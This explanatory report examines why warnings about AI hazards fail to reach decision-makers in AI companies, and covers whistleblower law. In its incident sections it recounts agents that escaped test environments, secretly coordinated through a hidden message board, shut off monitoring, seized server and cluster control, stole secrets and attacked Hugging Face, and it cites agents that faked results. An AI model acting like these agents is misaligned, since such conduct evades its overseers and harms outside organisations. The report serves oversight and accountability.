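Her team lead then decides what to tell his own manager. He must leave some things out, because executives could not read every concern in a large company. But he is also responsible for the launch date. "The model switched off a monitoring tool in three of forty runs" may become "some anomalies in oversight tests, under investigation", and a week later a green mark on a slide. Nobody has lied, but the executive who sees the slide has no reason to delay the launch.

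Even an executive who reads the evaluator's own words may not see why they matter. Responsibility may also be divided, with the head of security treating the result as a research problem, the head of research treating it as a security problem, and each expecting the other to stop the launch. An executive who does understand the concern may still decide to go ahead, and may be right to. The evaluator needs to hear the reason. Otherwise she cannot tell whether anyone considered her concern, and she will be less likely to raise another.

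### How many concerns arrive

A rough calculation shows how easily concerns get lost. Say that an employee notices a given hazard with probability 0.9 and speaks about it with probability 0.5, which covers both judging it worth raising and daring to do so. Her manager passes it on with probability 0.6, and the person with authority understands it with probability 0.5. These numbers are illustrative. The share of hazards that someone with authority comes to understand is

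0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.135,

or 13.5 per cent, although nobody along the way does worse than a coin toss. If the chance of speaking rises to 0.9, 24.3 per cent arrive. Perfect noticing would raise the figure only to 15 per cent, so a company that already notices most hazards gains little from better detection alone. A second layer of managers who also pass on 60 per cent would cut it to 8.1 per cent. So would a fall in the chance of speaking from 0.5 to 0.3, which might happen if employees never hear what became of their earlier concerns.

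A second route also helps. If a concern has two independent routes, each with a 13.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.135)², or 25.2 per cent. That is slightly better than keeping one route and raising the employee's chance of speaking up to 0.9.

But two routes are rarely independent, and the more steps they share, the less the second one adds. The evaluator may be able to write to either her team lead or a safety committee, but she has to notice the problem before she can use either route. If she is too frightened to write to one, she will probably not write to the other. The committee may ask her team lead whether the matter is serious, and both routes may end with the same chief executive, who is worried about the same launch.

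| What the two routes have in common | Concerns that arrive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.2% |
| The employee's noticing | 25.0% |
| Her noticing and her decision to speak | 23.0% |
| Both of these and the manager who passes it on | 20.3% |
| Every step | 13.5% |

The most useful second route therefore avoids the people most likely to block the first. For example, an anonymous channel can help employees who are afraid to raise a concern, but not if their messages go to an executive who does not understand them.

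### Why better teams reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, discovered the importance of speaking up through an unexpected result. In a study published in 1996, she compared drug errors in eight hospital units and expected fewer where nurses rated their manager and unit more highly. Those units instead had higher rates of detected errors, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

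Edmondson then sent a second researcher to observe the units and interview staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. He found large differences in how people talked about mistakes. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses described them as natural and normal to document. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" (Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001)). Edmondson concluded that the rate of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She also concluded that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

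Counts of reported errors can be misleading. In a hypothetical unit where staff are afraid to speak up, they might report only 4 of their 40 errors, while staff in a more open unit might report 16 of their 20. The open unit would look four times as dangerous, although it made half as many errors. An AI company that counts incidents by team faces the same problem. If it rewards team leads for low counts, it may teach their staff not to report incidents.

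Eight units are a very small sample, and Edmondson did not know the true number of errors in each. *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing* (Chang and Mark, 2011) later used data from 279 nursing units in 146 American hospitals, and its results were less clear-cut. PSNet's *Effects of Learning Climate and Registered Nurse Staffing on Medication Errors* (2011), a summary on a patient-safety website, describes a complex relationship in which the climate for learning from errors also interacted with how many nurses a unit had.

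Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences she found were "not an 'organizational culture' effect" but a feature of small groups, usually of four to twenty people. The averages in the calculation above can therefore hide teams from which almost nothing arrives. If half of a company's teams have a 0.9 chance of speaking and a 0.9 chance that the manager passes the concern on, and the other half have chances of 0.1 and 0.3, the company's averages are still 0.5 and 0.6. But 36 per cent of the good teams' concerns arrive, compared with about 1 per cent of the bad teams'. The executives hear plenty of bad news and may believe that their staff speak freely, even though they hear almost nothing from half the company.

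### Psychological safety and silence

Edmondson called what distinguished the open units psychological safety, a team's shared belief that a member can admit error or disagree without being punished or humiliated. Her 1999 study of 51 teams in a manufacturing company combined interviews, observation and surveys. Team members rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and outside observers rated the teams that learned more as performing better. The surveys cannot rule out that success made some of these teams feel safer.

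Psychological safety is different from safety climate, which is how much priority safety has. The evaluator may feel comfortable telling her team lead about the three bad runs, because he is kind and never loses his temper, but know that he will launch on Thursday anyway. In another team, she might be sure that a serious hazard would stop the launch but be too afraid of looking incompetent to mention an uncertain one.

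Status affects who feels safe speaking up. In 2006, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson published a survey of about 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. Doctors generally felt safer speaking up than nurses, and nurses safer than respiratory therapists. These gaps were smaller in units whose leaders invited other people's views and showed that they valued them. Where staff felt safer, they also put more effort into improving the unit's work. In an AI company, a junior evaluator may hesitate to contradict a famous researcher who says that her test is badly designed. He can make it easier for her to disagree by asking what he might have missed, especially if he asks before giving his opinion.

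Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can spread through a whole organisation. Their article was theoretical and reported no new data. They proposed that some managers fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that dissent is unhealthy. In their account, these managers build organisations that centralise decisions and do not ask staff for their opinions. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, even if most of them have never tried it. Executives then hear few objections and take this as agreement.

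In a follow-up study in 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various companies. Thirty-four of them remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. Common reasons were the fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer and the belief that speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small and the interviewees were young, so the proportion could be quite different among senior engineers.

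Detert and Burris tested whether managers' behaviour affects how much employees speak up in a chain of casual restaurants. They first surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager and their own willingness to speak. They then followed 223 shift managers over ten months and had the general managers rate how much each one spoke up, so that the second study did not rely on self-reports. Employees spoke up more to managers who were open, meaning that they listened to ideas and sometimes acted on them. Openness predicted speaking up more consistently than an inspiring style of leadership did, apparently because it made speaking feel less risky. The effect was strongest among the best performers. If the same is true in AI companies, a chief executive who inspires staff but argues with every objection may lose the advice of the company's best engineers.

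Whom an employee tells also matters. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, studied 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units did better when employees spoke to their unit's leader, who could act, and worse when they spoke mainly to co-workers with little power to change anything. So an evaluator who complains about a hazard only to co-workers who can't act on it brings it no closer to a decision, and those co-workers may come to think that management ignores warnings.

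### The Hugging Face incident as a failure of escalation

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a warning that did not reach a decision at an AI company. Most of the documentation comes from OpenAI itself, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published the same day.

In late May, an internal team saw that agents in training were leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both. After an alert on 27 June, responders also found the message board but let the evaluation continue. The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July.

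OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrative control of the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or why it mattered that agents were communicating. Other people in the company had seen the board more than five weeks earlier, and OpenAI's responders had found it eight days earlier.

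OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them with the attack a day later.

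OpenAI had therefore noticed the problem more than six weeks before the break-in, but it has not said where the warning stopped. Perhaps the team that saw the problem in May thought it unremarkable, told someone who did not pass it on, or told leaders who missed its importance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by employees. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of outside investigation at OpenAI's premises, but the investigators aimed to understand what the models did, not how managers made decisions.

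Press reports suggest that ambiguity played a part. An unnamed employee told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". Staff who have fixed several escapes without serious consequences may see the next one as routine. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which summarises both accounts, adds that models had reportedly shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests, so an evaluator who saw that happen in three of forty runs might not have been the first to see it.

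Responsibility was probably also divided. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and may need several specialist teams. A security engineer examining a crashed server will look for the weakness that let an intruder in, while an alignment researcher would be more interested in why agents that were supposed to work alone had begun to cooperate. After 5 July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found in the server, but it restarted agents that had learned to look for new weaknesses.

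OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". The appeal to hindsight is partly fair, because in May its researchers may have seen hundreds of strange behaviours that led nowhere, and they could not have stopped work for all of them. By 5 July, however, the company had seen the same agents misuse the same server three times, so hindsight is a weaker excuse. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, judged that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

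The emails that two employees had sent to top executives about weak monitoring failed at a different step. The executives read them but put the release schedule first, and the employees say that the company added no security measures. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. But a reporting channel could not have helped these two employees, because their concern had already reached the executives.

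### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI already had a written plan for AI safety incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also has sections on detecting and sorting serious incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk. In August 2026 the company said it was strengthening the plan with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had by then broken up the team responsible for that framework, a change the company described as streamlining.

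OpenAI now has automated systems that read its models' reasoning and actions and page researchers and security engineers about dangerous behaviour. Under the most specific new rule, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of finding a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. That is still quick compared with the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents carried out much of that attack within 13 hours.

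The new rule changes what happens when nobody is sure whether to stop an evaluation. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the evaluation unless someone can show that stopping is unnecessary. This also protects a junior engineer on a weekend shift, who can tell an annoyed researcher that the rule required her to stop it.

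On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the evaluations at 17:37. In between, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. If the rule had applied, responders would have had to pause the evaluation by about 12:33, more than two hours before the first of these thefts in OpenAI's timeline.

But the alerts on 27 June and 19 July both came from a cybersecurity tool, while OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI also plans to define triggers for security signals, but their effect will depend largely on what it classifies as severe. The 27 June alert was for suspicious activity inside the research network and might not have qualified, even though the responders had correctly worked out what was happening.

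OpenAI will also have to tolerate false alarms. If one severe alert in twenty is real, and responders can clear 60 per cent of the false ones in half an hour, they will pause seven or eight harmless activities for every dangerous one. Researchers who lose work to these pauses will press for a narrower definition of "severe". The rule will last only if leaders accept these pauses when work is busy and the memory of July has faded.

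| Step | What OpenAI announced in August 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Automated monitoring of tool-using training and evaluations for its most capable models | Strong, for behaviour that the monitors recognise |
| Judge it worth raising | Severity levels that say what staff must escalate, still in development | Less ambiguity, if the levels also cover new kinds of behaviour |
| Speak | A protocol for problems that employees detect, but no specific measure against fear or futility | Small |
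| Pass on | Alerts that go straight to researchers and security engineers | Strong for automated alerts, uncertain for an employee's hunch |
| Understand | Named teams that must take part in the response | Probably good, since security and alignment staff would see the same facts |
| Act | The 30-minute rule, and defined powers to stop and restart | Strong in an emergency, weak against a deliberate choice to keep to a schedule |
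| Hear back | No specific measure | None |

The rule for restarting evaluations may be as important as the rule for stopping them. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in early July but restarted them before its leaders understood what had happened. If one named person has to approve a restart, that person can refuse until someone explains what the agents were doing on the server. OpenAI has not said publicly who will have this power or whether that person will also be responsible for a launch date.

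OpenAI's own test of its monitoring is encouraging. The company estimates that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But before the test, OpenAI had studied the incident closely and used what it learned to improve its monitors for a review of past runs, so the system may do less well on a new hazard. The system also depends on reading the models' reasoning, which Pachocki has warned is becoming less reliable.

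The main limitation of the new rules is that they work best when an automated system detects the problem. The two employees who emailed executives were worried about a general weakness in monitoring, which no automated alert would have reported. The announced rules also would not have obliged the executives to change the schedule, so staff with similar concerns still depend on their leaders' willingness to listen.

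### Early warnings at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other companies' agents also attacked outsiders, as OpenAI's had. Anthropic said in July 2026 that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and Anadolu Agency reported that these dated back to April. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Meta made a similar admission. The New York Times report also names Google, and states that the three companies' systems attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

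If that is accurate, these warnings failed at the first step. Staff at Anthropic could have trusted their managers completely and still had nothing to tell them, because nobody had seen the agents leave the test environment. Improving monitoring would then do more good than improving meetings. But someone at one of these companies may have seen something and given a warning that got lost, as happened at OpenAI. Outsiders can learn from the companies' admissions that the attacks happened, but little about what individual employees knew beforehand.

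OpenAI's late-May warning became public only because the company disclosed it, after critics had demanded more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two of those critics, former board member Helen Toner and co-founder John Schulman. Comparing companies by how many missed warnings they admit would therefore repeat the mistake Edmondson nearly made with her hospital units, because a company that publishes nothing would look best.

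OpenAI may still have been worse than its rivals. The New York Times wrote that OpenAI's models had been involved in the largest known number of worrying incidents, and in those that experts found most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and frequent critic, blamed very bad security and sloppy training, but said other companies were not much better.

METR has counted 44 incidents across major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would help them explain why an agent misbehaved. To find out why nobody stopped it, they would also need to read staff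 messages and interview the people who saw the first signs.

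## Reporting channels, legal protection and retaliation

Staff who saw OpenAI's agents misbehave in May 2026 could also have bypassed their managers and reported it to the board or a regulator. They would have needed to know where to send a report and to trust that they would keep their jobs. A reporting channel is a route that a company or government sets up for such reports. A whistleblower is someone who discloses wrongdoing or danger at the organisation where they work, through a reporting channel or in public. Retaliation is any punishment for doing so, from dismissal to a bad reference.

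### From a report to a result

If the evaluator's team lead tells her that her three bad runs can wait until after the launch, she may decide to bypass him and report the matter. Whether she can use the company's reporting channel depends on who employs her. Contractors and outside organisations such as METR also test frontier models, and they may notice, for instance, that a developer publishes only its favourable results. If the company accepts reports only from employees, outside testers have to complain to their own employer, which relies on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

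The evaluator also has to fit her concern into a category. Many company hotlines are meant to catch fraud, theft and harassment, so the form may offer her "accounting", "discrimination" and "other". Whoever reads her report may close it the same day because a model's odd behaviour breaks no company rule. A company that wants to hear about AI hazards has to tell staff that they may report a danger or a departure from its safety framework. It also needs someone reading the reports who can tell a serious test result from a trivial one. Instead, reports often go to the legal department, whose lawyers represent the company, not the employee.

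An anonymous form hides an evaluator's name, but the details in her report can still identify her. Suppose five people, including her, have seen a test log, and her team lead thinks she is six times as likely as each of the others to have reported it, because she raised the problem at a meeting. He will then put the chance that she did it at 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent. Anonymity therefore gives the least protection to employees who first raise a problem openly, as most companies ask them to. It works better when many people could have written the same report, which is one reason to let more staff see test results.

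Investigators usually have to ask the team lead what happened, which reveals that somebody complained. If they answer to the head of research, who set the launch date, they also have a reason to find nothing wrong. Reports about an executive need a channel that the executive can't monitor or shut down, usually to a board member. OpenAI apparently lacked one during the inquiry into Altman's conduct, which ended with his return to the board in March 2024. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share relevant information confidentially with the investigators. They would have had to identify themselves when Altman was already chief executive again.

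The evaluator also needs to learn the result of her report. The company may have to keep any disciplinary action confidential, but it can usually tell her whether it repeated the test. If she reported anonymously, it can leave replies in an online mailbox that she opens with a case number.

Even a good reporting channel may be too slow for an employee who raises a concern two days before a model's release. If the investigation takes three weeks, customers will already have the model when it ends. A company could let whoever receives an urgent report ask for a short delay while someone checks the facts. Without that option, the channel will mainly help establish, after the release, who knew about the concern.

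### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe the terms as "extremely broad nondisparagement and nondisclosure provisions". A non-disclosure clause forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it reveals nothing confidential.

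Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox exposed the agreements, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and released most former staff from them.

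A clause can keep people quiet even if nobody enforces it. An engineer with most of her savings in OpenAI shares would have had little reason to test whether the company would carry out its threat. Kokotajlo became known because he refused to sign, but the public doesn't know who signed and stayed silent, so nobody can say how many warnings the agreements suppressed.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

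- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding earned equity;
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

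A company has most reason to resist the fourth commitment, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed and cannot undo a disclosure if the secret turns out to be harmless. But without it, a company could stall a report by never finishing the investigation. The signatories added that they would no longer need to go public once an adequate anonymous process existed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

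Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024.

Bullock and Arnold pointed out that a company that promises not to enforce a clause can still write a similar one later. Courts might refuse to enforce such a clause against a real whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still silence someone who could not afford to fight it.

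### What the companies publish

OpenAI has a separate policy on raising concerns. Anthropic put its main commitments into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Google and Meta rely on company-wide codes of conduct, and xAI included a short statement in its Risk Management Framework. The table gives the main terms the companies published in 2024 and 2025.

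| Company | How staff can report | Terms on retaliation and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To a manager, the legal or personnel department, or an anonymous hotline | Bans retaliation and confirms that confidentiality agreements do not prevent reports to government agencies |
| Anthropic | Anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer about breaches of the policy, with a route to the board if the report concerns that officer | Bans retaliation. Non-disparagement clauses may not prevent people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists |
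| Google DeepMind | Through Google's general channels, including an anonymous helpline | Google's code of conduct bans retaliation. It has no terms specific to AI hazards |
| Meta | Through the company's general channels, including an anonymous hotline | The code of conduct bans retaliation. It has no terms specific to AI hazards |
| xAI | No detailed public procedure | States that staff have whistleblower protection when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

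Anthropic's terms deal most directly with the problem of 2024. Under them, a former employee can criticise the company's safety record and tell a journalist that she signed a non-disparagement clause, so the company could not hide such clauses for long. But its reporting procedure covers only breaches of its own policy. If the evaluator found a danger that the policy did not mention, the officer could truthfully answer that the company had complied with the policy.

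At Google and Meta, a researcher would report a concern through the same channel that handles suspected bribery by a supplier. These companies have handled such complaints for many years and may investigate them more competently than a young firm, but they may be slower to see why a test log is alarming. None of these documents states how many reports staff make, how long the company takes to respond or how often a report changes a launch. A company could publish those figures without identifying anyone.

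### A danger that breaks no law

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law. California's general statute is one example, and in 2025 Bullock and Arnold called it the most important existing protection for staff of frontier developers. Legislators write rules for a technology after they have seen what it does, so an employee who recognises a new danger early may find that no law forbids it. Her employer could then dismiss her for reporting it.

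Bullock and Arnold illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff know users can easily get around, launches the model to keep up with its rivals and misrepresents the test results. If a disaster followed, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that covered this conduct. Until then, nobody could say with confidence that the company had broken the law, and an employee who reported it to a government agency might have no remedy if she lost her job.

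The Hugging Face break-in has since produced a real example. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested dangerous models in an environment with known flaws. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he bases the case on public nuisance and on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and says it is strengthening its safeguards. If Bonta wins, the weak monitoring that two employees had complained about to executives months earlier may turn out to have been unlawful, though they could hardly have known this when they wrote their emails.

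Legislators can close the gap by protecting employees who report dangers as well as those who report violations. American law already protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger and railway workers who report hazardous conditions. A very broad law could let an angry employee give technical secrets to a competitor under the pretext of warning about a danger, so legislators usually limit how speculative the danger may be and whom the employee may tell.

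### The law in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law with whistleblower protections specifically for staff of frontier AI developers. The European Union's AI Act extended the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to cover reports of breaches of the Act, with effect from 2 August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025, but it had not become law by early November 2026.

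| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which disclosures | Specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law related to AI, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
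| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the reporter or power to investigate | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees for a successful plaintiff | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

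Under California's SB 53, the evaluator would probably count as a covered employee because she works on the kind of risk the law covers. An infrastructure engineer who found the same log might not. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. Three bad runs out of forty are a reason to look for such a risk, but a court might not accept them as reasonable grounds for believing that one exists. The evaluator could report more safely after 200 more runs, but the model may already be on sale by then.

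SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with any officer or director whom the report accuses. The law therefore requires large developers to do much of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted companies to do internally. It does not include the signatories' proposals for an independent outside recipient or a right to go public.

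The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Staff at AI companies can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange encrypted messages with the office afterwards. For a little over eight months after the tool opened, the EU's whistleblower directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, so they had to rely on anonymity or on other laws.

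The EU Whistleblower Directive obliges companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. If an employer penalises a whistleblower, it has to prove that it had another reason. Whistleblowers may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive protects only reports of legal breaches, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. Far fewer reports of serious dangers would then fall outside the directive. An evaluator in Paris could rely on these rules in a French court, but her colleague in San Francisco probably could not.

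Grassley's federal bill would protect both of them if they worked in the United States, and it would also protect contractors. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to a federal court if she had no decision within 180 days. She would only have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. No contract could take these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop her from making a protected report. The bill offers no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme does, and Bullock and Arnold say it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers.

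Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. An employee who reports a danger would have to show that the company also failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase new to federal whistleblower law. A company could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had no protection. The bill also leaves out breaches of state law, although states have moved faster than Congress on AI, and it does not stop an employer from retaliating through an employee's visa.

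Outside evaluators would remain unprotected against the developer whose model they test, because they work for someone else. A similar gap weakened the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Grassley also helped write and which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Officials dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, and Congress later amended the law to close the gap.

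Double back pay may also compensate AI staff poorly. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for two years before she wins. The bill would double her $600,000 in back pay to $1.2 million. If her dismissal also cost her $3 million in unvested shares, she could still end up $2.4 million worse off, because courts have not settled whether such shares count as a loss. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity explicitly. They also want courts to presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise.

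Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee with jurisdiction over the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried to speed it through in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies. They may not take up the bill, but it had sponsors in both parties from the start.

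### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, after an investigation into a leak. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal story, whose reporters spoke to the researchers and to OpenAI. Hindustan Times also published the story, as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on keeping AI systems open to human inspection. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out, and Wang co-authored it. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised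 him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI. People familiar with the matter described friction over how much METR could see. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property.

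On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened an investigation within weeks. It had good reason to worry about secrets, since a rival could gain a great deal from a leading model's design. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging one of the company's meeting rooms.

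OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, the company called them to separate meetings and dismissed them.

The two sides agree on little beyond this sequence of events. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

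Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI responded that it "didn't have a problem with the access itself", but did not publicly explain what the problem was.

OpenAI told NPR that the three fired researchers had violated policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach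 of trust’*. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, The Indian Express reports. Balesni was less certain. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he says that part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people.

### What would settle the dispute

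Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers said they had acted "within the working norms of the time". OpenAI's statements refer to its policies. Both accounts could be accurate. If many employees messaged outside researchers on Signal and nobody objected, a norm allowed it even though a written policy did not. Employees who follow such a norm can still be disciplined if someone decides to enforce the policy, and that person can choose which employees to enforce it against.

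The most useful evidence would therefore be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. If it dismissed product engineers who had never criticised the company, its explanation would be much more credible, whereas if it only reminded them of the policy, the researchers' explanation would be much more credible. An investigator would also want the policies as written in September, the authorisation that Balesni says he had, a dated list of the alleged breaches, and messages showing who proposed the dismissals and why.

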